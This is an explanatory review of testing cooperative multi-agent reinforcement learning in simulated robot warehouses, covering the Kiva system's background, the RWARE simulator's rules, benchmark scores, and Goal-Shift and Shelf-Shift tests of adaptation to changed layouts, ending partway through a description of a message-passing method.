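# Testing cooperative robot learning in simulated warehouses when shelves and delivery points change

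## Why robot warehouses are used to test cooperative learning

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent is a program that chooses its own actions, and in a simulated warehouse each robot is one agent. Simulated warehouses full of shelf-carrying robots have become a common test problem for comparing MARL methods. Once a team has learned to fetch shelves in one warehouse, researchers can also move the shelves or the delivery points and measure how much of the skill remains.

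### The warehouse behind the simulators

The simulators are simplified copies of a commercial system developed by Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company that Mick Mountz founded in 2003. Its robots brought goods to the workers, whereas in most older warehouses the workers travel to the goods. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes how the system works. Products sit on free-standing shelving units about three feet square, called pods. Storage zones fill the middle of the floor, and workstations line the edge. When an order needs a product, a low robot drives under the right pod, lifts it, carries it to a workstation and, if necessary, turns it so that the correct side faces the worker. After the worker takes the item, the robot carries the pod to an empty storage cell, not necessarily the one it came from.

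With a small queue of robots at each station, a worker gets a new pod face every six seconds. Wurman and colleagues estimate that a bookseller shipping 100,000 boxes a day would need 25 stations and about 200 robots, or eight robots per picker. They also report that workers' output at least doubles. All three worked for Kiva, which sold the system, so that is a vendor's figure, but the office-supply company Staples did buy a permanent system after a three-month pilot. The Staples system opened in Pennsylvania in the summer of 2006 with 30 robots and grew to more than 150, which Wurman and colleagues believed was the largest group of robots working in any one building.

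Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and has since announced the deployment of its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities. Some of these robots carry single packages or push carts instead of lifting shelves. According to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (具身志, 2026), Scott Dresser, vice president of Amazon Robotics, said in October 2026 that most of the fleet transports things, while only several thousand robot arms handle the goods themselves. Amazon still uses shelf-carrying robots. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a tour of a site that can handle more than a million items a day with the help of Hercules, a descendant of the Kiva robot.

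These warehouse systems did not begin with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). In the Kiva system, a central program assigned orders, pods and robots to stations, and each robot's own software found a route with A*, a textbook shortest-path search. Hercules divides the work similarly. Amazon says that central planning software gives overall direction, while the robot decides how to move and finds its position from coded markers on the floor.

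Wurman and colleagues explain why they used quick rules of thumb instead of computing one best plan for the whole building. Orders arrive all day, and managers keep changing their priority. The problem can involve tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of storage bins. The best plan also depends on how the robots get in each other's way and how quickly people at the stations work, so any optimised plan would probably be fragile. Learning could be useful here because a learned policy (the rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action) is also quick to apply, and training might find better rules than an engineer would write.

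### What attracts researchers to the task

Success in a simulated warehouse is easy to count because a requested shelf either arrives or does not. The Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), the open-source grid simulator used in much of this research, gives a reward of 1 for each delivery and nothing for anything else. A mediocre team still delivers a few shelves, so the count can also measure partial success, which scores in some other test problems cannot. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) tested its methods on RWARE and on a combat game in which a team scored 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. In the combat game, the agents learned to run away and finished with scores near zero, which gave little idea of how well they worked together.

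The robots also have to share space. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments* explains that an empty robot can drive underneath standing shelves, but a loaded one must keep to the corridors. Real warehouses have the same problem on a larger scale. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, lists congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves among the effects of running hundreds of robots together. It measures congestion delay as the percentage of travel time that robots lose because of other robots, so a trip that takes 80 seconds on an empty floor and 100 seconds in traffic has a delay of 20%.

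How much cooperation this requires is debatable. Wurman and colleagues call their robots "essentially independent" because no robot needs another's help to finish its job. Some other MARL test problems require more cooperation. In Level-Based Foraging, a sister simulator to RWARE, food can be too heavy for one agent, so two or more must lift it together. Warehouse robots cooperate mostly by staying out of each other's way and not going for the same shelf. Robots that ignored each other could still deliver quite a lot on an uncrowded floor, so the warehouse tests teamwork best when it is crowded.

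Each robot also observes very little. In RWARE, the standard view is a three-by-three square of cells centred on the robot. This limit makes for an interesting research problem, but it is more a design choice than a fact about warehouses. A Kiva robot looked up the location of the pod it had to fetch, whereas an RWARE robot with the standard view has to move around to find a requested shelf, so it must learn to search as well as to carry.

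Researchers who study exploration, meaning how agents find out which actions earn rewards, also like the warehouse task because its rewards come late. A robot must find a requested shelf, lift it and bring it to the right cell before it earns anything, and then find an empty place for the shelf before it can start again. Early in training, agents act more or less at random. If a robot has five options at each step, its chance of choosing one particular sequence of ten actions is about one in ten million. Many routes lead to the same shelf, so the real odds are better, but they are still poor enough that some methods never learn anything.

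### The formal model

The usual mathematical model for a team with a common reward and private views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent picks its own action. "Partially observable" means that no agent has the full picture. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the present actions, and not on how things came to be that way. The model has these parts:

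| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of agents | the robots on the floor |
| S | set of possible states s | every robot's cell, heading and load; every shelf's cell; the list of requested shelves |
| Aᵢ | actions open to agent i; one from each agent makes up the joint action a | turn, drive forward, lift or set down a shelf, wait |
| P | probability of each next state s′, given s and a | which robot moves when two want the same cell; which shelf joins the request list after a delivery |
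| R | reward for the whole team at each step | 1 for every requested shelf that reaches a goal cell |
| Oᵢ and Ω | the observations agent i can have, and the rule that produces them from the state and joint action | the few cells around robot i |
| γ | discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much less a later delivery counts during training |
| T | number of steps in an episode | one working period, 500 steps in the RWARE experiments of Christianos and colleagues |

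An episode is one run of the simulator from start to finish. At each step t, robot i receives an observation oᵢ and adds it to its history hᵢ of earlier observations and actions. Its policy πᵢ then gives a probability for each action in light of that history, and the robot draws one. The simulator combines the n choices into a joint action, draws the next state from P, and gives the whole team the reward rₜ. The return is the total reward in an episode, and in training it usually carries the discount:

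G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , up to the last step of the episode.

The goal of training is to find the set of policies with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a delivery now, which encourages robots to make short trips. Researchers normally report results without the discount, so the return in standard RWARE is close to the number of shelves delivered.

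In these warehouse simulations, a "goal" is a grid cell where a robot must deliver a requested shelf. This is separate from the agents' objective, which is to maximise the return. Work on fleet routing uses "goal" more broadly for wherever a robot is heading next, even if that is a storage cell.

Christianos and colleagues use a slightly more general model in which each robot has its own reward and maximises its own return, given what the others do. If every robot instead receives the sum of the individual rewards, the model becomes a Dec-POMDP, and they made this change for two algorithms that require a common reward. Under a shared reward, a robot that backs out of an aisle to let a loaded teammate pass gains from the delivery, but so does a robot that spent the whole time spinning in a corner. The learning algorithm has to work out which of the two helped, a difficulty researchers call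 the credit assignment problem.

Control is decentralised because a single controller would have too many joint actions to try out. Ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations at every step, whereas a robot with its own policy chooses among five. Many algorithms compromise by training on data from all the robots and then having each robot act only on its own observations.

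### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between training and testing conditions. During training, a policy encounters some situations thousands of times and others never, and changing the warehouse alters which situations come up and how often. In a Dec-POMDP, the walls, shelves and delivery points are represented across the states S, transitions P and rewards R, so changing the warehouse means running the old policies in a different Dec-POMDP.

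Storage cells and aisles can change while a warehouse is running. Wurman and colleagues describe an electrician who needed to drive a large cherry picker onto a working Kiva floor. Staff blocked off a big area in the software, the robots went around it, and the stations kept receiving pods. This worked because the route search took the current map as input and could run again when the map changed. A learned policy with a narrow view has no such map, and what it has learned about the building is stored in its trained parameters. An RWARE robot also observes its own location, so its policy can come to rely on particular coordinates, and may still do so after the aisle there is gone.

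Goal cells are also part of the layout. Moving or adding one leaves the aisles passable and the robots' driving ability intact, but it changes where a delivery earns a reward. After a goal cell is moved, what the robots learned about where to deliver is wrong. After one is added, that knowledge is still correct but out of date, so the robots can keep using the old cells and ignore a shorter trip. Robots with a small view may also be unable to see the change, because the nine cells around a robot deep in the storage area can look identical before and after, even though the best direction to drive has reversed.

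Requests can change while the building stays the same. Customers want other products, orders come in bursts, or stations send work back. For example, according to 具身志, about 19.4% of requests to Vulcan, an Amazon arm that takes items out of pods, went to a person in early 2025 because the planning step failed, and the handovers caused extra shelf trips. The team can also change. Staples went from 30 robots to over 150, and a policy trained on a quiet floor then encounters queues that were absent from its training. Robots may also behave differently because a newer model accelerates differently, one breaks down in an aisle, or some of the team run another policy. For the other robots, a change in a teammate's behaviour is a change in the environment, even if the shelves haven't moved.

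In operating warehouses, several things usually change at once. *DeepFleet* tested four models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors excluded from training. The models forecast robot movements and do not control them, but the design does test them under conditions that differ from training. Their relative error in reproducing congestion ranged from 3.4% to 186.56%. The seven floors could differ from the training floors in layout, demand and traffic all at once, so the errors cannot be traced to any one of these. In a simulator, a researcher can move the goal cells and leave everything else unchanged, which is a good reason to use one even though it is crude.

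### Zero-shot tests, fine-tuning and reference scores

In a zero-shot test, researchers run a trained policy in the changed warehouse with no further training. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, where they test a learned component of a route planner on new numbers of robots, planning horizons and maps. Fine-tuning allows limited further training in the changed warehouse, before or during scoring.

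Testing robots without further training and testing them after fine-tuning both correspond to real situations. A cherry picker can turn up unannounced, and the robots have to cope at once. A new wing takes months to build, so the operator can train the robots in a simulated copy beforehand, and Kiva already used detailed simulations to design its customers' installations. Fine-tuning results mean little unless a study reports the amount of extra training, because with enough of it a policy could relearn the task from nothing. The fair comparison is with a policy trained from scratch in the new warehouse for the same number of steps.

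A raw drop in return is also hard to read. Suppose a team earns a return of 20 in its own warehouse and 8 after the shelves move. Perhaps the team failed to adapt. Or perhaps the new floor has longer trips and nobody could do much better. To tell these apart, researchers train another team directly in the changed warehouse and take its return as the reference score. Write J(π, w) for the expected return of policies π in warehouse w. Then the drop splits in two:

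J(π_old, old) − J(π_old, new) = [J(π_old, old) − J(π_new, new)] + [J(π_new, new) − J(π_old, new)]

The first bracket is the number of points lost because the new warehouse is harder, and the second is the number lost because the policies fail to adapt. If the reference score is 10, 10 of the 12 lost points come from the added difficulty and 2 from the failure to adapt. If it is 19, the new warehouse is almost as easy as the old one, and 11 of the 12 points come from the failure to adapt.

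The reference score comes from a training run, which can go badly, so a transferred team can beat it. This can happen when rewards in the new warehouse are so rare that training there from scratch makes no progress, while the transferred team already knows how to carry a shelf. The score also depends heavily on the algorithm. On the hardest RWARE task that Christianos and colleagues tried, robots that learned from one another's experience ended with returns about 70% higher than robots that learned separately, and about 160% higher than robots that trained a single common policy. A reference score from a weak algorithm would make almost any transferred policy look well adapted, so the reference team should use the same algorithm as the transferred team, with as much training and several random seeds (the numbers that fix the randomness of a training run).

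## The Multi-Robot Warehouse simulator and its standard results

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh released RWARE in 2020, together with the experience-sharing method of Christianos and colleagues. RWARE has few rules, but some seemingly minor ones affect how a trained team performs when the warehouse changes.

### The rules

The floor is a grid. Shelves stand in blocks two cells wide and eight cells long, with aisles between the blocks and goal cells at the bottom edge. The code comes with four sizes:

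| Size | Grid | Blocks (rows × columns) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 10 × 11 | 1 × 3 |
| Small | 10 × 20 | 2 × 3 |
| Medium | 16 × 20 | 2 × 5 |
| Large | 16 × 29 | 3 × 5 |

The warehouse is ten cells wide, with three shelf blocks of two cells each and four one-cell aisles. Each extra row of blocks adds nine cells to the height, eight for shelves and one for an aisle.

At every step, each robot chooses one of five actions: turn left, turn right, drive forward one cell, load or unload a shelf, or do nothing. The package's documentation page, *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, describes only the first four, but its code examples show five. A robot cannot reverse or move sideways, so turning around takes two steps.

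A robot's observation is a list of 71 numbers. Three give its coordinates and whether it is carrying a shelf, four give the direction it faces, and one marks whether it is on a path, where it may not put a shelf down. The other 63 describe the three-by-three square around the robot, with seven numbers per cell: whether a robot is there, which way that robot faces (four numbers), whether a shelf is there, and whether that shelf is on the request list. Users can widen the view.

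None of the 71 numbers marks a goal cell, so a robot cannot see one even from an adjacent cell. The robot can learn where deliveries count only by connecting past rewards with its own coordinates and movements.

The request list always contains R shelves. When a requested shelf reaches a goal cell, the simulator replaces it on the list with one drawn uniformly at random from the shelves not already there. By default, R equals the number of robots, N. R is 2N in "easy" tasks and N/2 in "hard" tasks, so two robots on a hard task share one request.

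The reward comes as soon as the requested shelf reaches the goal cell. The robot doesn't unload the shelf there or wait for a simulated worker. Before it can lift another shelf, it must put this one down in an empty cell that held a shelf at the start of the episode, which keeps the aisles clear.

The code can reward only the delivering robot or the whole team. For this reason, the Edinburgh group's guide to such simulators, *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, lists RWARE as "collaborative" and uses "cooperative" only for tasks in which all agents receive identical rewards. Most comparisons below use a shared reward.

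Simulated collisions waste time but cause no damage or safety stops. If several robots try to enter the same cell, the simulator lets one through and the others stay put. It favours a robot that is blocking others, and otherwise chooses arbitrarily.

### One delivery, counted in actions

Suppose an empty robot is in an aisle, facing the goal cell five cells ahead, and the shelf on its left is on the request list. The shortest delivery and return goes like this:

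| Actions | What happens | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Turn, forward, load | The robot drives under the shelf and lifts it | 3 |
| Turn, turn, forward | It carries the shelf back out into the aisle | 6 |
| Turn, five times forward | It reaches the goal cell and earns 1 | 12 |
| Turn, turn, five times forward | It drives back up the aisle | 19 |
| Turn, forward, unload | It puts the shelf back where it was | 22 |

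The robot has to turn around under the shelf because the cell ahead holds another shelf, and a loaded robot cannot drive under one. After unloading, it can pass beneath the whole block on its way to the next request.

At 22 steps a trip, one robot could make about 22 deliveries in a 500-step episode if every requested shelf were five cells from the goal and no other robot got in the way. Actual trips take longer because the robot first has to search for a requested shelf.

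### Why chance seldom earns a reward

If exactly one sequence of 12 actions led to a delivery, a robot acting at random would have a one in 5¹² chance of performing it, or about one in 244 million. Two robots acting for 500 steps start about a thousand 12-action sequences per episode, so they would need roughly 250,000 episodes to make one delivery.

That is far too pessimistic. Even here, the robot can turn round under the shelf to the left or to the right, and it can lift the shelf before, between or after the two turns. That makes six sequences of 12 actions, and detours and pauses add far more sequences that are longer. The robot can also deliver other requested shelves. Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025) tested robots acting at random in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation*, a student course project at Oral Roberts University. The average return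 was 0.05 with two robots on Tiny and 0.02 with four on Small. The Tiny result is equivalent to one delivery every 20 episodes, or 10,000 steps.

Robots that act at random find rewards, but rarely. In four million steps on Tiny, two such robots would deliver around 400 shelves, and an algorithm would have to work out from those deliveries which of the millions of other actions had helped.

### The algorithms in the 2021 benchmark

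*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues; first posted in 2020, final version published in 2021) compares nine algorithms from three families on 25 tasks, three of them in RWARE. Its results are the usual reference point for RWARE scores.

In independent learning, each robot treats its teammates as part of its surroundings. Independent Q-learning (IQL) estimates a Q-value for each action, the return the robot can expect after taking it, and mostly picks the action with the highest. Independent advantage actor-critic (IA2C) trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which predicts the return from the present situation. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) also limits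 how far one update can move the policy, by removing any incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. This lets it learn several times from the same batch of experience.

Centralised policy-gradient methods keep a separate actor for each robot but train the critic on information from the whole warehouse. The robots need the critic only during training. Multi-agent A2C (MAA2C) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) are versions of IA2C and IPPO with a centralised critic. MADDPG and COMA also have centralised critics, but theirs must estimate the value of particular joint actions in a situation, not only the value of the situation itself.

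Value decomposition learns one Q-value for the whole team and splits it into a Q-value for each robot. Value decomposition networks (VDN) assume that the team's value is a plain sum:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network that combines the robots' individual Q-values differently depending on the state of the warehouse. It constrains the network so that raising any robot's Q-value never lowers the team's (∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0). Each robot can then choose the action with its own highest Q-value, and together these choices maximize Q_team.

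Five of the nine algorithms (IA2C, IPPO, COMA, MAA2C and MAPPO) are on-policy, so they learn only from experience the current policy has just produced. The other four are off-policy and can reuse old experience stored in a replay buffer. Papoudakis and colleagues therefore gave the on-policy algorithms 40 million training steps on RWARE and the off-policy ones 4 million.

All the robots shared one set of network parameters, with each robot's identity as an extra input so that the robots could still behave differently. The researchers tuned every algorithm's settings on Tiny with four robots, which is also one of the three tasks they report. They trained each algorithm with five seeds and tested it 41 times during training, for 100 episodes each time. They reported the test with the highest average, which is a slightly flattering measure because it uses only each algorithm's best result.

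| Algorithm | Tiny, 4 robots | Small, 4 robots | Tiny, 2 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 49.42 | 27.00 | 21.16 |
| MAA2C | 32.50 | 10.30 | 8.38 |
| IPPO | 31.82 | 19.78 | 20.22 |
| IA2C | 26.34 | 6.54 | 8.18 |
| COMA | 1.16 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| VDN | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| IQL | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| MADDPG | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| QMIX | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

MAPPO's score of 49.42 means that each robot delivered about 12 shelves, or one every 40 steps. On Small, each robot took about 74 steps per delivery.

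The advantage of a centralised critic depends on how crowded the floor is. With four robots on Tiny, MAPPO scored more than 50% higher than IPPO, but with two robots they scored almost the same. Papoudakis and colleagues think this is because two robots rarely get stuck in the narrow passages, so knowing about the rest of the warehouse adds little. IPPO's results with four robots also varied much more between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of ±10.71, compared with ±1.22 for MAPPO.

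In the two Tiny columns, MAPPO's score also more than doubles when the number of robots doubles. The default settings double the number of requests too, from two to four, so a wandering robot finds one sooner. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from better cooperation and how much from an easier search.

These scores do not always match other papers' results on the same task. With four robots on Tiny, Christianos and colleagues got 40.10 from independent actor-critic, while Papoudakis and colleagues got 26.34 from the closely related IA2C. Christianos and colleagues rewarded each robot only for its own deliveries, whereas Papoudakis and colleagues rewarded every robot for all deliveries, which may explain much of the gap. Christianos and colleagues also found that a single shared policy did worse than separate ones, while Papoudakis and colleagues found that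 sharing parameters helped, especially where rewards were rare. A plausible reason is the identity input, which lets robots with shared parameters take on different roles.

### Why value decomposition failed

VDN and QMIX did well in most of the benchmark's other simulators but learned nothing on RWARE. Both algorithms fit the team's Q-value to the rewards received and pass the error back to each robot's own Q-value. When nearly every reward is zero, predicting zero everywhere is almost perfect, which leaves almost no error to divide among the robots. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition needs frequent rewards.

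Their own table suggests that the problem goes beyond decomposition, because IQL and COMA don't use it and also failed. All four algorithms that learned have critics that estimate only the value of situations, while all five that failed have to estimate the values of particular actions. Action values are harder to learn from a handful of rewards, since most actions in most situations never appear shortly before a delivery. Lack of experience alone can't explain the failures either, because COMA had the full 40 million steps.

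Limited exploration is probably another reason QMIX did poorly. QMIX takes random actions with a probability, called epsilon, that shrinks during training. Allman and colleagues started from default settings in which epsilon reached its minimum after 50,000 steps, or 100 episodes. At the rate they measured on Tiny, a team acting randomly would make about five deliveries in that time. QMIX learned nothing in two million steps with these settings. They then stretched the decline to five million steps, enlarged the replay buffer and trained for 20 million steps, and QMIX reached 3.25 with two robots on Tiny. Since they changed several settings at once, the result does not show which mattered most.

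Allman and colleagues also report that QMIX beat IPPO by a wide margin. But their IPPO scored at most 0.38 on a task where Papoudakis and colleagues got 20.22 from the same algorithm, so Allman and colleagues probably set up IPPO badly. The QMIX score of 3.25 is still less than a sixth of MAPPO's 2021 score.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A larger comparison removed the difference in training time. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave all eleven of their algorithms 40 million steps on three RWARE tasks with the hard request count. These are the mean returns for six of them, with the spread the paper reports:

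| Algorithm | Tiny, 2 robots, hard | Tiny, 4 robots, hard | Small, 4 robots, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 2.91 ± 0.82 | 17.1 ± 5.31 | 4.14 ± 2.12 |
| HAPPO | 1.46 ± 2.06 | 24.07 ± 0.71 | 9.69 ± 3.19 |
| MAT-DEC | 6.00 ± 8.49 | 27.85 ± 19.71 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| CDS | 4.00 ± 2.30 | 27.37 ± 6.88 | 4.11 ± 0.32 |
| QPLEX | 0.61 ± 0.45 | 11.73 ± 10.81 | 0.94 ± 0.63 |
| QMIX | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

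HAPPO is similar to MAPPO but updates the robots' policies one after another, so that each update takes the earlier ones into account. MAT-DEC uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. QPLEX is a more flexible form of value decomposition than QMIX, and CDS extends QPLEX with a bonus for robots that behave differently from one another.

Training QMIX for ten times as many steps did not improve its results. QPLEX and CDS did learn with four robots on Tiny, and Papadopoulos and colleagues take this as evidence against the 2021 conclusion that value decomposition needs frequent rewards. But the evidence is mixed, because QPLEX's spread on that task is almost as large as its average, and it delivered less than one shelf per episode on the other two tasks, where rewards are rarer. CDS did better, which again suggests that how the robots explore matters as much as how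 the algorithm divides up the value.

MAT-DEC has the highest average on Tiny with four robots, 27.85, but its spread is 19.71, so some runs must have scored far higher than others. An operator who could train only once might prefer HAPPO, whose runs nearly all ended with similar scores.

The 2025 team's MAPPO scores are far lower than those from 2021. On Tiny, the score fell from 49.42 to 17.1 with four robots and from 21.16 to 2.91 with two. The floor and robots are the same, but the request list is half as long. Part of the drop may come from different training settings, since the 2025 team used default values. Even so, comparisons of a robot team's scores before and after a layout change need to keep the request count constant, because changing it could easily affect scores much more than the layout does.

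The 2025 comparison also reports training times. On the RWARE tasks, MAPPO took 12 hours on average, QMIX almost two days, and CDS just over three. EMC, a method that rewards curiosity, took 19 days, and its return never exceeded 1.66.

More recent work has turned to larger teams. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) puts the robots in a fixed order and has each one predict what those before it are about to do. During training, each robot's critic learns how its action changes the value passed on to the next robot, and only the last robot's critic learns directly from the reward. The method beat MAPPO and HAPPO on every RWARE task tried, over ten seeds, with the same settings as MAPPO. The gap was widest with 8 and 12 robots, especially with 12 on the Tiny floor, which has only 110 cells. A version that kept the predictions but dropped the chain of critics did about as well as MAPPO,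 so the gain comes from the way the method assigns credit. The drawback is that the total computation for the predictions grows with the square of the number of robots. QMIX, also tested on RWARE, again failed to learn anything useful.

### Versions of the simulator

RWARE experiments differ most often in request count, but some also change the reward. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained four robots on Tiny with the easy request count and added a bonus of 0.01 whenever a robot first lifted a requested shelf. The bonus is much smaller than the reward for a delivery, but it arrives after about three well-chosen actions instead of twelve, which makes early learning much easier. Returns from this setup are not comparable with those in the tables above.

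Some researchers use a rewritten version of the simulator, mainly for its speed. InstaDeep's *RobotWarehouse Environment* is part of Jumanji, a collection of simulators written in JAX, a programming library that can run them on graphics processors. Papoudakis and colleagues measured about 0.8 milliseconds per step for four robots in the original simulator, so 40 million steps take almost nine hours on one processor core, not counting the time spent on learning.

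The Jumanji version ends the episode as soon as two robots collide or one attempts an invalid action. It also gives each robot a list of the actions currently available to it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this version and notes the difference. Ending episodes early can lower scores a lot. In the original, a team that collides once every 100 steps still plays the full 500-step episode and loses very little, but in Jumanji its episode ends after about 100 steps. Robots trained in the original had no reason to avoid collisions, so moving them to Jumanji is a serious change of conditions even if every shelf is in the same place.

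Jumanji's default task can also be misleading. It has four robots on a floor with the same blocks as Small, but its request list holds eight shelves, which would count as easy in the original simulator.

### What the standard tasks hold fixed

Within a standard task, the shelves start in the same cells in every episode, and the aisles, goal cells, number of robots, length of the request list and episode length stay fixed. Only the robots' starting places and the requested shelves change between episodes. The 2021 benchmark therefore tested robots in the same warehouse where they had trained for millions of steps, so a policy could memorise the way to the goal cells by their coordinates without scoring any worse. In *CAMAR*, a paper about a different simulator, Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik (2025) criticise RWARE's fixed layouts for limiting diversity. *Coordination Matters* (2026), which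 examines what delivery counts leave out, still uses the same three combinations of floor and team as the 2021 benchmark.

Since January 2022, users of the simulator have been able to supply their own warehouse as a small text drawing, with an x for each shelf, a g for each goal cell and a dot for open floor. The example in the documentation is a seven-by-seven room with eight shelves in a diamond and two goal cells along the bottom. A user can move a goal cell by changing two characters. Later researchers built modified warehouses, such as Goal-Shift and Shelf-Shift, to test trained teams.

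A trained policy will also run unchanged in a new layout, because its observation has 71 numbers whatever the size of the floor. Changing the number of robots is harder. The identity input in the 2021 setup has one slot per robot, so a network trained for four robots has no slot for a fifth.

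## Goal-Shift and Shelf-Shift: extra delivery points and shelves moved to the walls

Researchers at Seoul National University built Goal-Shift and Shelf-Shift to test whether robots adapt better to a changed warehouse when they tell one another what has surprised them. In *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of robots in one warehouse, then gave them a little more training in each of the two altered ones. Pairs that exchanged messages about surprises delivered the most shelves on Shelf-Shift, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the messages help a team adapt. But those pairs were already ahead before the shelves moved, and afterwards they lost a larger share of their score than robots that never communicated.

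### The training warehouse

Lee and colleagues kept RWARE's five actions and three-by-three view but changed several other settings, which rules out a direct comparison with the scores in the 2021 benchmark:

| Setting | 2021 benchmark | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| Episode length | 500 steps | 50 steps |
| Requested shelves | as many as there are robots | 4 |
| Reward for a delivery | 1, for every robot | 0.5 for the carrier, 0.125 for its partner |
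| Reward for returning the shelf | none | 0.5 for the carrier, 0.125 for its partner |
| Obstacles | none | 3 closed cells, placed afresh every 1,000 steps |
| Training | 40 million steps (on-policy) | 10 million steps |

A robot that takes a shelf out and brings it back to its original cell earns a total reward of 1, and its partner earns 0.25. Lee and colleagues chose this split to ease the credit assignment problem. Each robot is rewarded mainly for its own work, but the smaller reward gives its partner a reason not to get in the way. The researchers use these rewards for training and report scores as the number of shelves delivered.

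The obstacles make this warehouse more varied than a standard RWARE task. They move about 10,000 times during training, so a policy that relied on every aisle staying open would do badly. The shelves and the delivery point don't move, so a policy can still learn their coordinates.

The fifty-step episodes are very short. The best pairs deliver about 2.5 shelves per episode, so each robot makes one full trip and sometimes a second delivery.

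### The two changes

Goal-Shift has more goal cells than the training warehouse. Lee and colleagues meant this change to help, like a company opening new outlets to get goods out faster, and expected adaptable robots to start using the new cells quickly. Shelf-Shift moves the shelves towards the walls, which makes the task harder because the shelves next to a wall end up behind other shelves.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts distribution shifts into changes to the starting state, the transitions, the rewards, the observations and the way the policy runs. Goal-Shift changes the rewards, since robots now earn a reward for carrying a requested shelf onto certain cells that used to give none. Shelf-Shift mainly changes the starting state. It also affects where robots can go, because a loaded robot cannot pass under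 a shelf and can put its own shelf down only where a shelf stood at the start.

After the 10 million training steps, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each pair in a changed warehouse for 10 batches of episodes. They report a batch size of 10. If that means 10 episodes of 50 steps, fine-tuning took an estimated 5,000 steps in total, or 0.05% of the original training.

Fine-tuning would also involve only about ten learning updates, after roughly 20,000 in training, because A2C, the algorithm behind most of the methods, normally updates its networks once per batch. With the optimiser and learning rate that Lee and colleagues used (Adam, at 0.0005), one update changes each network weight by roughly 0.0005 at most, so ten updates change it by no more than about 0.005. This test is therefore close to a zero-shot test. Other researchers have given trained teams far longer to practise on a new floor.

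### The forerunner: messages about confusing rewards

The idea of telling teammates about surprises comes from *Promoting Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Confusion-Based Communication* (Abu, Rosenschein and colleagues, 2021). In one of its test problems, taxis carry passengers around a small grid. A taxi that finds a street blocked tells the other taxis, so they can learn about the blockage without driving into it.

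Abu and colleagues define an agent's confusion as the gap between the reward r that it received and the reward r̂ that it expected, divided by the reward received:

confusion = |r − r̂| / r

The agent calculates r̂ by subtracting its value estimate for its present situation from its estimate for its last one. A taxi that expected 5 and received 10 has a confusion of 0.5.

Abu and colleagues tried two kinds of message. Under mandatory broadcast, each agent sends its most confusing experiences in full, and the others add them to their own training data. With learned messages, each agent sends one symbol from a fixed set, and training rewards it for symbols that reduce either its own confusion or the whole group's. The symbols have no meaning at first, so the agents have to work out a code together.

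Abu and colleagues trained the agents, changed the environment without warning, and measured what fraction of its earlier score the group kept. They repeated each experiment eight times. In a game where agents must clean a river so that apples can grow, agents without messages kept 6% of their score after the largest changes, while agents that tried to reduce the whole group's confusion kept 27%. The gain in the taxi problem was smaller, from 27% to 34%, and may be due to chance because the results varied so much between runs.

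This definition of confusion would not work in a warehouse because it divides by the reward, which is zero at nearly every step in standard RWARE. Lee and colleagues raise the related objection that a measure based on one step's reward picks up random noise and ignores later consequences. They therefore base their messages on surprising observations, which a robot can have at every step, whether or not it has just earned a reward.

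### How the unexpectedness messages work

Lee and colleagues call their method the Unexpectedness Encoding Scheme with Reward, or UES+R. They add it to IA2C, in which each robot learns separately. At every step t, each robot does the following:

1. It predicts what it should be seeing now. A small neural network f takes the robot's previous observation oₜ₋₁, its previous action aₜ₋₁ and the message it had then received from its partner, which the partner sent at step t − 2.
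2. It subtracts its actual observation from the prediction. The result, xₜ, is the "unexpectedness":

   xₜ = f(oₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁) − oₜ

3. It compresses xₜ into five numbers with an encoder, a network layer that keeps as much of the information as it can:

   m_UES = Enc(xₜ)

4. It chooses five more bits, each 0 or 1, in the same way that it chooses its movements. This second message is m_R.
5. It joins the two into a message of ten numbers and sends it. The partner receives it at the next step as an extra part of its own observation.

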